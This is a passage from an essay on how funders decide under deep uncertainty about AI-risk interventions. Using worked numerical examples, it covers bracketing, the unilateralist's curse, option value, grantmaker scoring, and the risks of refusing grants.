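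The foundation may do better to reduce the harm it is worried about. Suppose it spends part of the grant on explaining how the United States and China could verify an agreement, and this reduces the damage of a race from −100 to −60 while the potential benefit stays at +100. The campaign then breaks even when the chance of caution is 37.5%, and its expected value is between +12 and +28 across the foundation's range.

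### Setting aside what we can't judge

Bracketing means setting aside the consequences we are clueless about and deciding by the rest, instead of trying to determine the campaign's total effect. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea formally. It divides consequences among "beneficiaries", which can be people, parts of people's lives, or regions of space and time. We are clueless about a beneficiary if one option is better for it under some of our probability functions and the alternative is better under others.

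They apply this to a simplified version of Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and Make-A-Wish. In their version, nets are worth +10 to one child and a wish is worth +1 to another. Future generations get −100 if natural resources run out and +50 if they don't. Granting the wish leaves the chance of running out at 30%, while saving a child might put it anywhere from 30% to 80%. When everyone is counted, the wish has an expected value of +6 and the nets have one between −60 and +15, so neither option is clearly better. Bracketing sets future generations aside and compares only the +10 from the nets with the +1 from the wish, so it favors the nets.

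Kollin and colleagues describe two forms of bracketing. In the bottom-up form, we consider beneficiaries one at a time, drop each one we are clueless about, and add up the effects on the rest. In the top-down form, we find the largest groups whose total welfare we can compare across the options. We rank one option above another if it is at least as good for every such group and better for at least one. If one option is better for some groups and worse for others, we can't rank the two this way.

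Both forms favor the nets, but they can give different answers in other cases. Suppose a doctor has three patients, Ann, Ben and Cara. Treatment A helps Ann by 1 and either Ben or Cara by 10. Treatment B does nothing for Ann but helps whichever of Ben and Cara A would not have helped, by 20. The doctor has no idea which of the two A would help.

Treatment B always does 20 units of good in total across the three patients and A always does 11, so B is better. But the doctor is clueless about which treatment is better for Ben, or which is better for Cara. Under the bottom-up form, the doctor ignores them both, considers only Ann and chooses A. Under the top-down form, the doctor chooses B, because it is clear which treatment does more good in total. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer the top-down form.

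Both forms can rank options in a circle. Suppose our choice among three options affects two people's welfare, and the second person's benefit also depends on a fact we know nothing about.

| Option | First person | Second person, if the fact is true | Second person, if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

We are clueless about whether A or B is better for the second person, so A ranks above B because it is better for the first. B ranks above C for the same reason. But C ranks above A, because in both cases the second person gains much more from C than the first person loses. Someone who ranks options this way might accept a series of trades that leaves them with something worse than they started with.

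Kollin and colleagues avoid this with a version for sequences of decisions, which excludes any plan that leads to such a loss. They acknowledge that this version may not always recommend gathering information, even when that seems necessary. This is a serious weakness for a foundation unsure about its effects, because the research it brackets out might have made it less clueless.

It can also be hard to say who the beneficiaries are. Almost any act changes who will be born, so it is often unclear what it would mean for an act to be better for a particular future person. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better than individual people as the beneficiaries in the distant future. But people care about regions only because of who lives in them, so it is odd for the verdict on an act to depend on where we draw the boundaries.

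The philosopher Brian Hedden raises an objection that applies to the general idea. If the reasons concerning one person don't balance exactly, a clear benefit to someone else doesn't necessarily decide the matter, because there was no tie to break. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes what it needs to prove, since on the bottom-up view cluelessness about a person means that person provides no reason either way. Their own case for bracketing is mostly that it gives intuitive answers in examples like the one about nets. Bracketing gives people who share the intuition a way to make it precise, but little further reason to believe it.

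We usually know less about the distant effects of an act than about its immediate ones, so bracketing tends to favor near-term work. In the running case, the foundation first sets aside future generations. It also doesn't know whether the campaign will raise or lower the risk to people alive today, so it has to set them aside too. If the alternative is malaria nets, the foundation should buy the nets, because they clearly benefit the children who would sleep under them and the campaign has no equally clear benefit.

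This verdict would change if the foundation became confident about the campaign's effect on the next ten years. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive would save 8,000 lives in expectation. At GiveWell's 2018 estimate of $4,500 per life, saving that many people with nets would cost $36 million. Bracketing therefore favors benefits we can judge, and preventing an AI catastrophe could be one of them if we had good evidence about how to do it.

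### When one enthusiast is enough

A foundation is rarely the only possible funder. Suppose ten foundations receive the same harmful proposal, and each has an independent 10% chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one funds the project.

When many people could each take an action alone, the person who acts will tend to be whoever has most overestimated the benefits, even if nobody is selfish or biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this the unilateralist's curse. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who expected little harm when he brought a few European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have brought rabbits, but it took only one person to do it, and the rabbits spread across the country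 and destroyed large areas of farmland.

People can share what they know before anyone acts, but this may not resolve the disagreement, and sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous. Each person can also ask what they would believe if everyone else thought the project was a mistake, since only then would their own decision make the difference. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate each person should require before acting when the true value of projects varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and people's estimates have errors with the same standard deviation. Someone deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero. With two people, each should require at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

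People can also keep their own opinions but defer to a group when they act. The group might follow an existing law, hold a vote or imagine how a vote would go. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research that combined DNA from different organisms until they could agree on safety guidelines. They agreed on guidelines at a conference the next year.

Deferring also leads groups to turn down good projects. Suppose each of the ten foundations recognizes a good but unconventional project 40% of the time.

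| Approvals required | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 95% |
| 3 | 7% | 83% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | almost never | 0.01% |

If good and harmful projects are equally common and have equally large effects, requiring three approvals gives the best results. A majority vote stops nearly all the harmful projects but also most of the good ones. When all ten foundations must agree, the most pessimistic one decides, because each has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues consider this a reversed form of the unilateralist's curse, and give United Nations Security Council vetoes as a possible example.

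The figures depend on the foundations making mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same adviser, they will usually approve or refuse together. The chance that somebody funds a harmful project then falls toward 10%, but a vote no longer protects much against it.

A foundation can use the same numbers without organizing a vote. Funders reject 60% of good projects and 90% of harmful ones, so each time another funder judges a project on its merits and rejects it, the odds that the project is good fall by a third. The foundation in the running case starts with a 51% probability that the campaign is good, so a single rejection lowers that to 41% and reverses the decision. If it started at 80%, three rejections would lower the probability to 54%, and a fourth would lower it to 44% and reverse the decision. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that the unilateralist's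 curse is weaker when people learn from what others have chosen not to do.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection that people we now admire often acted against the wishes of their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession.

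"The Unilateralist's Curse" answers that we may remember lone successes better than lone failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the public. These replies are plausible, but they don't show whether a particular field has too much unilateral action or too little. The curse is most worrying when many people could act, any one of them could do so alone, and nobody can undo the result. A national advertising campaign has all three features to some extent, whereas a private briefing for one lawmaker mostly doesn't.

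### Keeping options open

Another approach is to look for "robust" choices, which do reasonably well however events turn out. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney recommends AI policies that increase option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when we know more.

One way to look for such policies is to imagine several futures in detail and follow a proposal through each. AI Futures' *Early US policy priorities for AGI* warns that some ideas look great at first but become so "messy and confusing" when examined this way that it is hard to tell whether they would help. In the case of the campaign, public alarm could strengthen support for an agreement if Washington and Beijing were already negotiating, but it could lead to a crash program if China had just taken the lead. The exercise can reveal that a proposal isn't robust but can't prove that it is, because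 nobody may have imagined the futures in which it would backfire. It can still improve the proposal, for example by persuading the campaigners to drop any suggestion that the winner will rule the world.

The most developed proposal for governments is *Radical Optionality*, from the Institute for Law & AI. It recommends that governments prepare to regulate, instead of regulating now or deciding not to. They would build strong regulatory institutions with flexible legal authority and the information to use it well. The proposal assumes that AI could transform society within ten years, that nobody knows which powers and dangers it will bring, that governments will inevitably get involved, and that building competent institutions takes years. Bullock (2026), a researcher at the institute, writes that "only ideologues claim to be certain" about the future of such a poorly understood technology.

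Karnofsky's objection that giving a government an option isn't neutral applies to this proposal. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a government uses a new power well, for a benefit of 50, and a 20% chance that it abuses the power, for a loss of 100. Otherwise it does nothing. Granting the power has an expected value of −5, even though good use is more likely than abuse.

The best reply to Karnofsky's objection is that governments may intervene whether or not anyone prepares them, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed. If a government already has the power to intervene, expert staff may help it use that power better. In the example, raising the chance of good use to 40% and lowering the chance of abuse to 10% would change the expected value from −5 to +10. So the objection is strongest against new legal authority and weaker against hiring experts or collecting information. Even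 collecting information has risks, since officials who learn how powerful AI has become may decide to race.

Building capacity outside government raises a similar question. A foundation unsure about the campaign could instead train researchers and policy advisers, hoping they will know better what to do. But whether the training helps or harms depends on what they do later, perhaps at an AI company, so nobody can judge the training without judging that later work. Training people is better than acting now only if they will learn more or choose more wisely than the people making decisions today.

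Research is more plausibly robust, because it does little harm beyond its cost while it stays private. Its larger effects begin when someone publishes or uses it. A researcher can therefore study a question first and decide whether to publish after seeing the results. Separating the two decisions works well when the danger is in the details of a result, but less well when just knowing that something is possible would help others achieve it.

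### What grantmakers do

Grantmakers combine several of these methods, usually with less arithmetic. At ARM Fund, a principal investigator assesses each application in writing and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers can add their own scores. The fund approves applications whose average score is above a threshold, which it expects to set between 2.5 and 3.

Because scores can be negative, a manager can distinguish a harmful project from a useless one. Averaging also gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because one manager's strong objection can block a project that has only moderate support, though a mild objection usually can't. If three managers give the campaign 5, 4 and 4, it easily passes. If a fourth gives it −5, the average falls to 2 and the fund rejects it. A fourth score of −2 would leave the average at 2.75, which might be enough to pass.

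ARM Fund is willing to back projects that will probably fail, if success would be valuable enough. Unlike a venture capitalist, it considers some outcomes worse than losing the money, so it tries to screen out grants with a high enough chance of doing great harm. Its main concerns are work that makes AI progress much faster and work that makes dangerous AI look safe.

This screen would catch Project C, which usually helps a little but occasionally does great harm. If applied too strictly, it would also reject projects with much better prospects. A project with a 70% chance of +100 and a 30% chance of −100 has a large chance of serious harm, but its expected value is +40. The screen is therefore a useful prompt to examine the harm, but it shouldn't replace weighing that harm against the benefit.

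Legal and reputational worries also influence which risks funders take. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which made many small AI safety grants, decided to close in 2026. One of its managers writes in *Closing the LTFF* that a meaningful share of the grants they were most excited about were legally complicated or could have damaged the reputation of the fund's host, the Centre for Effective Altruism. These included grants to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy advocacy. Over time, the manager began to consider only what the host could easily handle.

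The manager regards the host's caution as reasonable, but it makes other funders' decisions harder to interpret. The campaign is close to policy advocacy, so a cautious foundation might reject it without judging whether it would help. Another foundation would be wrong to treat that rejection as evidence of harm without asking the reason for it.

Most of the LTFF's remaining money will go through Lightcone Commons, a new grant allocation system that is expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Evaluators rank the projects, and each funder chooses which evaluators to follow and how much weight to give them. This lets people who disagree about AI support different projects. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost. But sharing the cost doesn't by itself prevent the unilateralist's curse, because one enthusiastic funder may still be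 enough to get a project funded.

### Refusing also has a direction

Refusing a grant can also make things worse, though many of these precautions treat refusal as the safe choice. If the campaign has a 51% chance of doing good, then compared with making the grant, refusing has a 51% chance of leaving things worse and an expected value of −2. The risk of doing harm is therefore as much a reason to approve the grant as to refuse it.

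Refusing doesn't stop others from trying to influence officials, either. If groups worried about AI risk stay silent, lawmakers will hear mostly from companies, their investors and industry-backed networks such as Leading the Future. The foundation will spend its money on something else, which will also have unpredictable effects.

A foundation can often make a grant next year, but it can't take back a message people have already heard. This is one good reason to lean toward refusing for now if the foundation expects to learn something in the meantime. Otherwise, it will face the same choice next year with less time left to influence events.

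Many people also think it is worse to cause harm than to fail to prevent it. A foundation that counts the harm it causes as just 5% worse than an equal benefit would refuse the campaign, because 51 − 1.05 × 49 is slightly below zero. If the odds of success were 60 to 40, it would refuse only if it counted harm as more than 50% worse. A modest version of this view can therefore decide very close cases without ruling out most ambitious work.

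People who refuse to work at AI companies because the work might do harm face a similar question. Karnofsky considered what would happen if everyone who shares his concerns left the field. He expected progress to slow slightly but thought the result would be bad overall, because people who don't believe in the risks would take over most of the investment and much of the talent. His stake in Anthropic justifies some suspicion, but anyone who disagrees also has to predict what the remaining developers would do, and can't assume that leaving has no effect.
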